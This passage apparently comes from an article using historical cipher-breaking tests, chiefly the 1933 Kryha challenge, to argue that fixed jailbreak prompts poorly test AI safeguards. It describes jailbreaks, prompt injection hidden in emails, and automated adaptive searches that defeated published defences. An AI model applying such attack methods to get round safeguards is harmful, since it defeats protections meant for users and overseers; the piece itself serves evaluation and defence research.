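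Groups of 26 letters would come from a message of 676 letters, around 60 per cent of the length of Birkhahn's. An analyst who tested one group for each wheel position would then miss the right position about half the time. The remedy is to test several groups for each position and average the results, which takes longer but uses more of the message. (German is easier, because its letters are more uneven. About three quarters of Pommerening's 26-letter German pieces passed.)

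Matching the disk's letters would probably have failed first. In a thirty-word order, a typical letter occurs about six times in the ciphertext. Two rows of six letters should produce between two and three matches at the right shift and one or two at a wrong one. With 25 shifts to choose from, several wrong ones would match as well as the right one by luck. Friedman's team might still have found the wheel's position, but then got stuck or had to guess words.

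The 2 hours and 41 minutes is therefore a result for a long message, and doesn't show that the team could have read any Kryha message that quickly. But keeping messages short would not have made the machine safe for an army, which sends many messages a day and can't change its alphabets for each one. An analyst can stack messages that start from the same setting, as Hitt did in 1929, when he needed only the first 26 letters of each. His notes show that he also made use of the machine's small stock of alphabets before he knew the wheel's steps. He noticed that the letter counts of his 2nd and 12th columns agreed, as did those of the 3rd, 13th and 24th and of four other sets. He concluded that the columns in each set shared an alphabet, so he could use what he learned about one to fill in the others.

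### Why another key would not have helped

Birkhahn had chosen his alphabets rather badly. The disk contains the runs ACBD and WYXZ, which are barely shuffled, and Callimahos remarks that whoever made up the sequences at random had not done it too well. Birkhahn could therefore have objected that the Army had been lucky with his key. If the solution had depended on those runs, it would have shown only that users should shuffle more thoroughly.

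The method did not depend on how the alphabets were ordered. The test for the wheel's position works with any alphabets, since renaming letters doesn't affect the index of coincidence. Matching the rows works for any order of the disk, and the last stage is a simple substitution whatever the order of the frame. Perfectly shuffled alphabets would have given the analysts almost no extra work. The only other part of the key was the wheel's starting position, and they were ready to test all 17. In AI safeguard terms, the method was closer to a universal jailbreak than to a narrow one.

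The method required the sequence of steps, a reasonably long message, and a plaintext whose letters were unevenly common, as they are in every European language. The makers could control only the steps, and with the adjustable wheel of the later model, an analyst no longer knew them in advance. This repair was sensible but incomplete, because however the user set the wheel's 52 screws, the steps of a full turn still added up to 179, which is 23 modulo 26. The disk therefore advanced by the same amount with every turn of the wheel, and analysts could still use that regularity.

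Kumpe claimed no more than the solution supported. He told Birkhahn that it confirmed the Army's opinion of "this model of the Kryha machine". If the machine's owner had mixed two new alphabets, started the wheel at a different position and sent another 200 words, the team could have solved that message by the same steps.

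## Fixed tests and adaptive tests

### The argument from precedent

Friedman's team needed only one message to show that the Kryha was insecure, so it is tempting to test AI safeguards just as cheaply. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. One fixed message settled whether the Kryha was secure.
2. A fixed prompt stands to a safeguard as that message stood to the machine.
3. Ciphers and safeguards are alike in the respects that matter.

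Therefore, one fixed prompt can settle whether a safeguard is secure.

The argument fails at premise 2 because "fixed" means something different in each test. In 1933 the fixed message was what the analysts had to break, whereas a fixed red-team prompt is itself the attack. The argument fails here even if premise 1, about what a single success or failure can prove, and premise 3, about how far a language model resembles a clockwork machine, are both true.

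### The sample and the attack

Tests of this kind have two parts, the sample that the attackers have to break and the attack itself. Akin's conditions covered only the sample, and neither he nor Birkhahn restricted the method. The team could count letters, guess words or bring in more people, and if one approach failed they could try another.

Jailbreaks have the same two parts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on language models and defences against them, defines a jailbreak as a transformation T that an attacker applies to a request the model would normally refuse:

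```
jailbreak prompt = T(forbidden request)
```

The forbidden request is the sample and T is the attack. A judge decides whether the attack worked by comparing the model's answer with the original request rather than the jailbreak prompt, because T may have changed the wording too much for the prompt to be a useful guide. Someone who writes a prompt in advance and sends it unchanged has fixed both the request and T, whereas Birkhahn fixed only the sample.

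Tests can therefore differ in which part the organisers hold fixed:

| Test | Sample | Attack | Who moves last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kryha challenge, 1933 | One fixed message | Free | The analysts |
| One prompt, or a stored set of prompts | Fixed | Fixed | The developer, if the prompts are known |
| Bounty with set questions | A fixed list of forbidden requests | Free | The attackers |
| Open red-teaming | The attackers choose it | Free | The attackers |

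A bounty is a prize for anyone who can break a system under stated rules. The organisers may publish a list of forbidden questions and let people use any method to get the model to answer them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe a contest much like this, in which more than 500 people attacked set scenarios by their own methods. The Kryha challenge resembles such a contest far more than it resembles a fixed prompt, because Birkhahn set the problem and let the solvers choose their methods. However, he offered no prize, only one small team took part, and the team could not put questions to his machine.

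The last column of the table matters because whoever moves last can respond to what the other side has done. Once Birkhahn had posted his message, he could do nothing more to protect it, and the analysts had as long as they liked to look for a weakness. With a stored prompt, the developer moves last and can train the model to refuse that wording, or teach a classifier to recognise it, while the prompt stays the same.

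The real counterpart of a fixed prompt in 1933 would have been a fixed method of attack. Suppose the Army had tested every cipher machine by counting the letters of a whole message and assuming that the most common one stood for E. The Kryha would have passed easily, even though Friedman's team broke it in less than three hours. In Callimahos's tally of Birkhahn's message, the most common letters are J, M and X, with 53 occurrences each. If the machine had used a single alphabet, the letter standing for E would have occurred about 148 times. The index of coincidence for the whole message is 1.00, the value expected for random letters. Almost any other machine that changed alphabets often enough would also have passed.

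Premise 2 becomes roughly true if "a fixed prompt" is replaced with "a fixed list of forbidden requests that skilled people may attack as they please". But the conclusion then applies to bounties, not to the easy single-prompt test that made the argument attractive.

### What the attacker may see and do

Even with a free choice of method, attackers can only use the access they have. Cryptographers have sorted this access into standard levels. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, the paper that proposed public-key encryption, define three:

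- In a ciphertext-only attack, the analyst has only enciphered messages.
- In a known-plaintext attack, the analyst also has a substantial amount of the matching plaintext.
- In a chosen-plaintext attack, the analyst can submit any number of messages and see how the system enciphers them.

At every level the analyst knows the general design, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

The Kryha challenge was a ciphertext-only attack. Birkhahn's assurance that the message was in good English doesn't change this, because Diffie and Hellman allow a ciphertext-only analyst to know the statistics of the language and to guess probable words. Using a machine, which Birkhahn had offered in January, wouldn't have changed it either. A chosen-plaintext attack requires the analyst's chosen text to be enciphered under the secret key, and the team could have enciphered text on the machine only with alphabets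 of their own.

Such answers would have made the problem almost trivial. An analyst who could use Birkhahn's own machine with his alphabets in it, but could not look at them, could encipher A repeatedly to get the disk letter opposite A at each step. If the wheel starts at its first position, 115 As are enough to bring all 26 disk letters past that point, and the known steps give their order. The repeated letters reveal the wheel's starting position. From the first position, for example, the first and ninth letters must be the same. Enciphering each of the other 25 letters once then shows where it sits on the frame. Recovering the whole key takes about 140 letters and no statistics, while Friedman's team had to work from the letter counts of a 1,135-letter message.

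A known-plaintext attack would have been nearly as easy. Each plaintext letter and its ciphertext equivalent link one position on the frame to one on the disk, so an attacker could probably have worked out both alphabets from a few lines of matching text with simple arithmetic.

Diffie and Hellman call a ciphertext-only attack the weakest threat and consider any system that fails against it totally insecure. Known plaintext is common, for example when a company publishes a press release that it earlier sent in cipher. They write that before about 1960, users had to keep old messages secret or paraphrase them before release, because they could not trust their ciphers to withstand a known-plaintext attack. Chosen plaintext is harder to get, but an attacker might send a business proposal to a competitor and hope that the competitor enciphers it for head office. Military aircraft that identify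 themselves by enciphering a radar station's challenge are also exposed to chosen-plaintext attacks, since the enemy can send the challenges when they fly over its territory.

Diffie and Hellman recommend using the stronger attacks to certify a system. These attacks are more realistic, and they save work because many systems that are hard to analyse from ciphertext alone fail immediately when the analyst also has plaintext. Diffie and Hellman describe the ultimate test as an assault by skilled cryptanalysts under "the most favorable conditions". Friedman's team was skilled, but it had the lowest level of access. A test with so little access was enough to reject the machine, but it would have been a poor basis for certifying one.

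Attackers who can get ciphertexts deciphered have still more access. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998) distinguish two versions of this attack in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*. In the non-adaptive version, often called a lunchtime attack, the attacker can have ciphertexts deciphered only before receiving the target ciphertext. In the adaptive version, the attacker can continue afterwards, choosing each new ciphertext based on the target and earlier answers, and can have anything deciphered except the target itself.

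Bellare and colleagues proved that security against the non-adaptive, or lunchtime, attack does not guarantee security against the adaptive one. For example, a cipher that withstands the lunchtime attack still withstands it if the sender adds a meaningless letter to the end of every ciphertext and the receiver ignores that letter. But an adaptive attacker can change the last letter of the target, which makes it a different ciphertext, ask for its decipherment, and get the secret message back. Someone who had to write all the questions before seeing the target would almost certainly miss this fault, however many they wrote.

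### Security against every attacker in a class

Modern cryptographers build the attacker's freedom into the definition of security. Katz and Lindell, in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, give the general form: a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". Power covers the attacker's access and computing resources. It does not cover strategy, because nobody can foresee every strategy, and past attempts to do so have failed. Katz and Lindell call this the arbitrary adversary principle. Roughly, the claim is:

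```
for every attacker A in the class:
    the probability that A achieves the break is below a stated limit
```

A certificate that limits attackers to an ordinary paid account and forty hours of work has this form, because it doesn't restrict how they spend the hours. Developers of defences often have an even more ambitious goal. *AISA* (2026), which proposes a defence for language models, aims for safe output for any jailbreak prompt.

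A fixed prompt tests such a claim against one attacker, who sends a single message and gives up regardless of the answer. Friedman's challenge also involved only one team of attackers, but they searched for the best attack their access allowed. They therefore represent the rest of the class much better, though still imperfectly, because another team might have found an attack they missed.

Failing to state the class of attacks also causes trouble. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, complained that people had called signature schemes "secure" without saying against what kind of attack, so it was no surprise when somebody broke one with an attack its designers had not considered.

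The class of attacks is hard to define for language models. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares them with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Researchers attacking image classifiers could agree on a limit, such as changing the brightness of each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. With a language model, any text might be an attack. It is also hard to define what counts as a successful attack. For example, if a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the user has learned nothing.

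Fixed prompts give everyone the same clear test, but a tester can also make a test clear by defining a break more precisely. Cryptographers deal with vague definitions in this way. Katz and Lindell report that students often begin by calling a cipher secure if nobody can find the key. A "cipher" that ignores the key and sends the plaintext unchanged would meet that definition, so a better description of a break is needed. A tester of AI safeguards can list the forbidden requests and specify what would count as a useful answer. The tester can also limit the attackers' hours and access while letting them choose their own prompts.

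### Levels of access to a model

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a language model. At the lowest level, the attacker can send any input but sees only the final text. At the next, the attacker also sees scores, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. At the highest, called white-box access, the attacker has the whole model and can observe its internal states and calculate how a small change to the input would affect them.

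These levels only partly match the cryptographic ones. Reading only one output would correspond to a ciphertext-only attack, but people who attack models rarely have so little access. Even the lowest of the three levels is closer to an adaptive chosen-plaintext attack, since the attacker picks every input and can study each answer before writing the next. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak defence, assumes this much access even when the attacker cannot see inside the model or its safety classifier. White-box access goes beyond anything in Diffie and Hellman's list. The nearest equivalent for the Kryha would be opening Birkhahn's machine and reading the alphabets, which would leave nothing to solve. An attacker with a copy of a model, however, may still have to work to defeat its safeguards.

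Attackers may also be able to change the system. In a presentation for NIST, Vassilev lists control over the training data, the model or its source code alongside query access. He rightly lists the attacker's knowledge separately, since someone with an ordinary account may have read a detailed description of the classifiers, while an employee with access to the model may know very little about them.

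A tester who sends one fixed prompt uses almost none of even the lowest level of access. Any customer can send a second message based on the first answer, but this tester doesn't. Friedman's team used all the access it had, which was much less than a customer of an AI company has.

### Three harder cases

Some tests are harder to classify as fixed or adaptive. A useful scale for them comes from Goldwasser and colleagues, who ranked attacks on digital signatures by how much the attacker can adapt. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check with a public key. In each attack, the attacker can get some messages signed before trying to forge a signature. In a generic attack, the attacker lists the messages without looking at the victim's public key, and so can use the same list against anyone. In a directed attack,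 the attacker sees the public key before writing the list but gets no signatures until the list is complete. In an adaptive attack, each request can depend on the signatures already received.

*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for AI services, mentions a collection of 1,405 jailbreak prompts that researchers found in the wild. Sending all of them to a model tests far more wordings than sending one, but the attack is still generic because nobody chose the prompts with that model's safeguards in mind. The developer may also have trained the model on the whole collection.

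The best argument for a stored set of prompts is that some real attackers also reuse existing prompts. They copy one from a forum, paste it in and move on if it fails. A large and recent collection is a fair test of a safeguard against these people, and a developer could honestly report the result as such. Attacks prepared elsewhere can also succeed. *From Models to Services* cites a program whose output had attack success rates of 86.6 per cent on GPT-3.5 and 46.9 per cent on GPT-4 when it was transferred to those older OpenAI models. But a stored set is not a fair test against the people who write the prompts that others copy, and a single prompt is a poor test even against the copiers, because they have many to choose from.

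In some automated tests, one language model attacks another by reading each answer, rewriting the prompt and trying again, typically for about twenty queries. Because the prompts depend on the answers, this is an adaptive attack on the signature scale. Nasr and colleagues, however, do not count such programs as adaptive when testers take them from earlier work and run them unchanged on a new defence. The two classifications differ because the program changes its prompts but not its method of searching for them. The arbitrary adversary principle covers every possible search method.

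The solution of the Kryha can be written as an attack program that would work for any alphabets on the 1924 machine. On the later model with the adjustable wheel, the program would have the wrong list of steps and would probably find no convincing index at any position. A person would notice that something was wrong and look for another regularity, such as the disk's constant advance with every full turn. A test that uses an attack program therefore adapts only within the limits set by the program's author, and it becomes much stronger if somebody studies the failures and changes the program.

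Suppose an expert studies a model's safeguards for a month, writes one prompt, sends it once and accepts the result. The test is fixed in that the prompt doesn't change in response to the model. But it is also a directed attack, because the expert adapted the prompt to the safeguards before sending it.

Directed attacks can break schemes that resist other attacks. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a signature scheme by Michael Rabin in which the public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes. The signature of a message is its square root modulo n. For an attacker who only sees signatures on messages that other people chose, forging a signature on a given message is provably as hard as finding the primes. An attacker who chooses the messages can pick a number x and ask for a signature on its square. A square modulo n usually has four square roots, so about half the time the signer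 returns a root y other than x or −x. The largest common factor of x + y and n is then one of the primes.

With n = 77, for example, the attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, and submits 23, the remainder after dividing by 77. The signer may return 45, whose square also leaves 23. The sum of 10 and 45 is 55, which shares the factor 11 with 77, so the attacker learns the secret. (Real keys use primes far too large to find by trial.) A list of ten such requests, all written before the first signature arrives, fails about once in a thousand tries. The attacker must know the scheme and n, but needs no feedback.

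Friedman's team was in a similar position. They got no responses from Birkhahn's machine, so everything they knew about it came from earlier study and the message itself. But unlike the expert with a single prompt, they could try as many solutions as they liked on paper before replying to Birkhahn.

A prompt written for one safeguard can be a serious test of that safeguard. It becomes a generic attack when someone reuses it word for word on a different model, or on the same model after the developer has changed the defence.

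## What a passed test and a failed test can prove

The argument from precedent assumes that one fixed message settled whether the Kryha was secure. It did, but only because Friedman's team solved it. A single solution proves that someone can break a machine. Proving that nobody can would require ruling out every possible attack, and a failed attempt rules out only the attack that was tried. If the team had stopped at five o'clock without an answer, the Army would have learned only that four people with one message had failed to break the machine that day.

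Akin was therefore right to warn Birkhahn that a failure to decipher the message would not by itself be a reason to adopt the machine. The Army had already rejected the machine by analysis, so a failure would most likely have meant that the team had run out of time or made a mistake. Premise 1 overstates the importance of the message, which only confirmed the Army's earlier verdict.

A break can also prove less than it seems to. In 1917 Parker Hitt's wife visited Riverbank Laboratories, the private research institution in Illinois where Friedman then worked. She brought a cipher device of her husband's, in which the user arranged strips of mixed alphabets in an order set by a key, and challenged Friedman to solve a message. He correctly guessed that, as an inexperienced user, she had chosen RIVERBANK LABORATORIES as the key. He tells the story in a lecture reprinted in NSA's *The Friedman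 Legacy* (2006). His solution showed that Mrs Hitt had chosen a bad key, but it showed very little about the device. The Kryha solution was much more damaging because it would have worked with any key.

### No successes in n attempts

A pass still has some value, which depends on how many attacks the testers tried and how they chose them. Suppose that a fraction p of all the attacks that matter would succeed, and that the testers draw n of them at random, independently of each other. The probability that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest success rate that the result leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

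```
upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)      (about 3/n when n is large)
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. Some values are:

```
attempts, all failed      1      10     100    1,000   30,000
upper bound              95%     26%    3.0%   0.30%   0.01%
```

After one failed attack, testers can't rule out that 95 per cent of attacks would work. To support the invented certificate's limit of one success in ten thousand, they would need about 30,000 attempts with no successes.

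Even that number assumes random, independent draws, and tests of chat models rarely come close to that. Nobody has a list of all possible jailbreaks to draw from. Many stored prompts are variations on each other, so a thousand of them may provide only as much evidence as a few dozen independent ones. Real attackers also look for the best attack they can find rather than drawing at random, they can keep trying, and others can copy whatever works. A safeguard that fails on only one prompt in ten thousand could therefore still fail often if attackers all use that prompt.

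Sending the same prompt many times doesn't solve the problem. A chat model usually generates its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. If a tester sends one prompt 1,000 times and the model always refuses, that prompt's success rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, which is useful to know if many people are likely to copy it. But the tester has still sampled only one prompt, so the bound on the share of prompts that work is no tighter than it was after the first attempt.

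### How likely the test was to find a hole

The formula fits a set of stored prompts better than it fits a team like Friedman's. His analysts were searching for a solution and used each result to choose the next step, so their attempts were not independent draws. For a search, the useful number is the probability that it would have found a serious hole if one existed.

Suppose that half of all systems of some type have a serious hole, and testers examine 200 of them. A weak test catches a hole 5 per cent of the time. It finds 5 of the 100 holes, so 195 systems pass, and 95 of those, or 48.7 per cent, have a hole. The test has barely changed the original 50 per cent. A strong test that catches 90 per cent of holes leaves 110 systems that pass, of which 10, or 9.1 per cent, have one. The general formula, for a starting probability h and a catch rate c, is

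```
probability of a hole after a pass = h(1 − c) / (h(1 − c) + 1 − h)
```

This assumes that testers never report a hole that isn't there, which is reasonable if they can demonstrate the break. Under that assumption, the probability of a hole after a break is 100 per cent, however weak the test was.

The starting figure matters as much as the test. Fifty per cent is probably generous to AI safeguards, since the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025. If 90 per cent of systems have a hole, a system that passes the strong test still has a 47 per cent chance of having one. That is hardly better than the weak test's result with a starting figure of 50 per cent.

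Testers seldom know their catch rate. They could estimate it by running the same test on systems with known holes, such as older models that others have jailbroken, and counting how many of those holes it finds. A fixed prompt that works on none of these systems has a catch rate close to zero, so its failure on a new model is almost no evidence that the model is safe.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, reaches a similar conclusion without a starting probability. She argues that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would very probably have produced evidence against the claim had the claim been false. The 90 per cent test comes fairly close to this standard, but the 5 per cent test is nowhere near it. Mayo rejects assigning probabilities to hypotheses, which the example above does. A reader who finds the 50 per cent figure arbitrary can therefore drop it and look only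 at the catch rates.

The severity of a test also depends on the claim being tested. Counting the letters in Birkhahn's whole message severely tests whether the machine uses more than one alphabet, but barely tests whether it is secure. Similarly, sending a model one prompt a thousand times can severely test the claim that it refuses that prompt. A developer can accurately report the result as refusal of that prompt, but it would be a mistake to report it as resistance to jailbreaks.

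### Three ciphers tested at Riverbank

In 1919, Friedman nearly recorded a false pass for a cipher machine that AT&T had developed for the Army's printing telegraphs. He describes the case in a foreword to his old papers on the machine (Friedman, 1948). The machine combined two paper tapes of random characters, one 1,000 characters long and the other 999, to produce a key of 999,000 characters. AT&T's engineers, the Signal Corps and the Army's cryptanalysts all believed that nobody could read its messages without the keys.

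Friedman's staff at Riverbank disagreed and explained their method to Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Mauborgne of the Signal Corps. He replied that the Army now used the machine with tapes of varying lengths, and that this defeated their solution. Both sides agreed to settle the matter with 150 challenge messages that imitated one day's traffic among four stations. The first batch included four plaintexts by mistake. Riverbank reported the error and received a new batch on 8 October.

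After about six weeks of work, often twelve hours a day, Friedman's six assistants had given up. He went on alone until 8 December, when he too ran out of ideas. He was still sure the method was right, so he checked whether someone had made a mistake copying the punched tapes onto paper. In one of three crucial messages, he or an assistant had left out a single character. After putting it back, he found the letters EQUIP, the start of the solution, in ten minutes.

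If Friedman had not checked the copying, the machine would have wrongly passed a test in which seven people had worked for up to two months on 150 messages. He doubted that the Army would ever have offered him a second set. In 1933 Akin asked for a second person to check Birkhahn's enciphering, which protected the test against the sender's mistakes but not against the solvers'. Someone who sees only that the solvers failed can't tell whether the cause was a copying error or a strong cipher.

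A break is much easier to check than a pass. Friedman's staff reconstructed the Army's key tapes, used them to encipher three messages of their own and mailed the messages to Washington. Mauborgne deciphered them on his machine with his own tapes and conceded at once. A pass cannot be demonstrated in a similar way, because the attackers have no result for others to check.

The break didn't settle what the Army should do with the machine, either. The Army stopped work on the system and stored the machines. In 1942 it urgently needed secure teletype links and better equipment was not ready, so it revived the method as a stopgap at Friedman's own suggestion and used it until early 1943.

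Mauborgne's own cipher device, later known as the M-94, did pass its test. It had 25 disks on a shaft, each with a different mixed alphabet around its rim, and the key was the order of the disks. Mauborgne enciphered 25 messages with one key and sent the first 25 letters of each to Riverbank and to Herbert Yardley, who ran the codebreaking section of military intelligence. (Friedman dates this to 1919, but *The M-94 Test Messages* (Meroke, 1982) gives April 1918.) Neither group solved any of them, even after Mauborgne revealed that one contained the words "are you". Friedman said this failure led Mauborgne to go ahead with the device. The Army adopted it in 1921 and used it for at least ten years, as did the Navy and the Coast Guard. The Army thus drew the same conclusion from this pass that Akin refused in advance to draw from the Kryha message.

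Years later, Friedman found the plaintexts in an old file. The analysts had looked for words that usually begin military messages, but most of the plaintexts read like sentences from a chemistry book. One began "picric acid is explosive", another concerned the Welsh town of Llangollen, and the words Mauborgne had revealed came from "yvette are you going shopping". Friedman complained to Mauborgne that the test had been unfair, and Mauborgne blamed a subordinate who had prepared the messages.

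The plaintexts were odd, and the Army also had not given the testers the 25 disk alphabets. An enemy could have copied these from any captured device, and Meroke notes that the messages are easier to solve with them. The Marquis de Viaris, a French cryptologist, had published a way to solve messages from an earlier device of the same type, but Friedman had not yet come across his book. These problems gave the test a poor chance of showing whether the M-94 was weak in service, though they don't prove that it was. The Army should therefore have given the pass little weight.

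The third device was the British Army's 1917 improvement of a cipher device by the Victorian inventor Charles Wheatstone, in which two rings of letters of unequal size moved against each other. A magazine article by James Chiles calls the new version the Pletts Cryptograph. British, French and American cryptologists approved it for use by all the Allied armies, and the British manufactured about 11,000. Someone in Washington then suggested that Friedman test it too.

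Friedman received five very short messages. Callimahos, in an essay that the NSA volume also reprints, calls this "a most unrealistic test". Friedman worked out that the alphabet on one ring came from the keyword CIPHER, but he could not find the other keyword. He asked his wife Elizebeth, who worked with him, to say the first word that came to mind when he said "cipher". She said "machine", which was the second keyword. Chiles writes that the whole job took three hours and that the first message described the cipher as absolutely indecipherable. The Allies abandoned the device.

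The British could have replied that the cipher was sound and the keywords were bad, as Parker Hitt could have said of his wife's message. That would have been fair for those five messages, but around 1923 Friedman found a better method that, according to Callimahos, would have made the problem very simple. One lucky guess was therefore better evidence about the cipher than the approvals of three armies. It is hard to say why, because none of these accounts describes what the earlier examiners did.

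Anything that makes a test harder for the attackers makes a pass weaker evidence of security and a break stronger evidence of weakness. Friedman had only five telegrams, far less than an enemy would have had, so his success was impressive and a failure would have meant little. In the Kryha test, by contrast, Akin's conditions all helped his team, which makes the break slightly less damning, but a pass would have been stronger evidence than the M-94's. A single fixed prompt puts the attacker at about as great a disadvantage as possible, so if it works, the safeguard has a serious weakness.

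### Prizes for breaking a system

Many similar offers have followed Birkhahn's. Companies sometimes promise money to anyone who can break their security products, then advertise the unclaimed prize as proof of quality. In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, Schneier (1998) gives three reasons to ignore such claims.

Contest rules are usually unfair because the sponsor decides what the attackers see and what counts as winning. In the mid-1980s, the designers of FEAL, an encryption method, published a ciphertext and offered a prize for the plaintext. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly and, according to Schneier, everyone agrees that it was badly flawed. The analysis is also uncontrolled. Ten people who each spend 100 hours may all have tried the same things, or may not have been competent. The pay is poor too. At $125 an hour, a $10,000 prize covers two weeks of an expert's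 work, with no guarantee of winning it.

Schneier compares this to offering $10,000 to the first person who breaks into his house and steals a book. If nobody does, perhaps no burglar heard about the offer, or perhaps one got in and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to steal. The last possibility is also serious for AI safeguards, because people who find a jailbreak may prefer to use or sell it instead of reporting it.

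Schneier does allow exceptions. The security company RSA offered prizes for factoring large numbers, and he thought this was a good contest because researchers already wanted to work on the problem. He published full details of his own cipher, Twofish, and offered $10,000 for the best criticism, without a fixed definition of a win. He thinks a system earns trust through the amount of analysis it has survived, whether or not anyone offered a prize.

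The messaging company Telegram ran a contest that avoided some of these faults. It offered $300,000 and let contestants act as Telegram's own server and tamper with the traffic, which is much more access than Friedman had to the Kryha. Telegram reported in *Crypto Contest Ends* that nobody had deciphered the secret chats. It had claimed only, in its *Security Contest Winter 2013-2014 FAQ*, that such a result would be "indirect evidence" that deciphering the traffic was hard, which seems about right. Cryptographers who later analyzed the next version of the protocol learned far more than the contest had shown. They found four attacks on it or on the official apps, and they proved that a slightly modified version was secure under stated assumptions.

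Economists have tried to use unclaimed prizes to measure security. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) measures a system's security by the lowest expected cost of finding and exploiting a hole in it. If a company offers a standing reward of $50,000 for every new hole, repairs each one and eventually receives no more reports, then presumably nobody can find another for less than $50,000. A passed test then gives a dollar figure for security, but only if everyone capable of finding a hole has heard of the reward, trusts the company to pay and would rather sell to the company than to a criminal. Ozment develops the idea as an auction but also finds fundamental problems with it.

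Schechter suggests that a system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief. He adds in a footnote that this fails if the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. A universal jailbreak makes this possible, because the finder pays for it once and can then reuse it. A reward that seems large compared with the harm from one bad answer may therefore be far too small.

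Lie and Satyanarayanan give the best reply to Schneier in *Quantifying the Strength of Security Systems*. They accept his criticism of existing contests but attribute the problems to sellers running the contests and inventing their own rules. In their proposal, an independent organisation first has its own experts examine the product and rejects it if they find a flaw. If they find none, the organisation invites the public to attack the product, with a stated scenario, reward and duration. The seller pays a fee smaller than the reward, and the organisation covers its losses much as an insurer does. A product that survives gets a certificate with an expiry date, because attacks improve.

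This answers the charge of unfairness well and the complaint about money fairly well, since the organisation could offer several times a typical yearly salary. It doesn't answer the complaint about uncontrolled analysis, because the organisation still can't tell who tried or how hard. Lie and Satyanarayanan admit that the link between reward, duration and strength is unknown, and that surviving for ten months is probably not ten times as good as surviving for one. Their certificate also records only the result of a search, namely that nobody claimed a given reward in a given time. Much of a buyer's confidence would have to come from the experts' examination beforehand.

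### When one test could be enough

A single test can certify something if testers know in advance that it is the worst case. Suppose engineers have proved that, of all the loads a small bridge will carry, the heaviest permitted lorry at the middle of the span strains it most. If the bridge holds that lorry, the proof lets them conclude that it will hold every lighter one. But nobody has proved that any particular prompt is the hardest for a safeguard to resist, and a prompt that defeats one model may fail on another that is weaker overall.

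One test may also be enough if a system behaves the same way throughout. The Kryha behaved the same way under every key, so one solved message was enough to show that it was insecure. But it did not hold up equally against every method of attack, so if a simple letter count had failed to break it, that would not have shown that other methods would fail too.

The third possibility is a mathematical guarantee that covers a whole class of attacks. Researchers have had some success with this for image classifiers. In a method called randomised smoothing, a program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, researchers can calculate a distance within which no change to the picture will alter that answer. The calculation has a small, stated chance of being wrong because it relies on random samples.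 The guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as they stay within that distance.

Text has no agreed measure of distance, as Rando and colleagues pointed out, so anyone offering a guarantee for a language model must first choose which changes it covers. Erase-and-check, a defence that Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, covers attacks that add a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) to a forbidden request. It uses a filter that labels text harmful or safe. In the simplest version, the filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until d tokens have been removed. The program blocks the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

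If the attacker has added at most d tokens to the end of a request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the program blocks the prompt whenever the filter would have flagged the request by itself. This proof holds whichever tokens the attacker adds.

The cost rises quickly if the attacker may put the extra tokens elsewhere. For a prompt of 40 tokens, of which up to four may be additions, the program needs:

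| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 5 |
| In one block anywhere | 155 |
| Scattered anywhere | 102,091 |

More checks also produce more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless texts, a program that runs it on 21 versions of each prompt could block up to 21 per cent of harmless prompts, though probably fewer, because the versions resemble each other.

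The guarantee holds only for attacks in the class, which excludes rewording a request instead of adding to it, and adding d + 1 tokens. SmoothLLM, another defence from 2023, by Alexander Robey and colleagues, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote on the model's answers. Its guarantee assumes that the attack stops working once enough characters have changed. This is plausible for attacks that use apparent nonsense, but much less so for attacks in ordinary prose, which people can usually still read with a few misspellings.

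A fixed test becomes useful for certification when the filter has a guarantee like that of erase-and-check. The developer runs the filter on a sample of plain forbidden requests, and for each one it catches, the proof guarantees that it will also catch the same request with any addition of up to d tokens. The sample has to be large and representative, because the proof doesn't cover requests that the filter misses in their plain form. Even if the filter catches all of 300 randomly chosen requests, it could still miss up to about 1 per cent of such requests in their plain form.

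## Experiments that compare fixed and adaptive attacks on language models

A guarantee like erase-and-check's covers only a narrow class of attacks, so developers of most safeguards have to rely on experiments. Since late 2025, several groups have compared fixed and adaptive attacks on the same systems. The adaptive attacks usually did much better, but the size of the gap depends on what the researchers counted as an attempt and who judged the answers.

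### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues released a study of 12 published defences. For most of these, the developers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. They presented the work at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference.

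Only two of the 12 defences were tested against jailbreaks. The best attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time against one, which adds a protective text to every prompt, and every time against the other, a form of training called Circuit Breakers. The remaining ten were tested against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in something the model reads for an innocent user, such as an email. Prompt injection is a somewhat different problem, because the model has to finish the user's task and can't simply refuse.

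For eight of the ten they used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. The fixed attack was a single template that came with the benchmark. The adaptive attack was a search program, in which one language model proposed attacks, another scored the results, and the program went on changing the most promising ones for up to 800 queries per task. For two of the underlying models, the percentages of successful attacks were:

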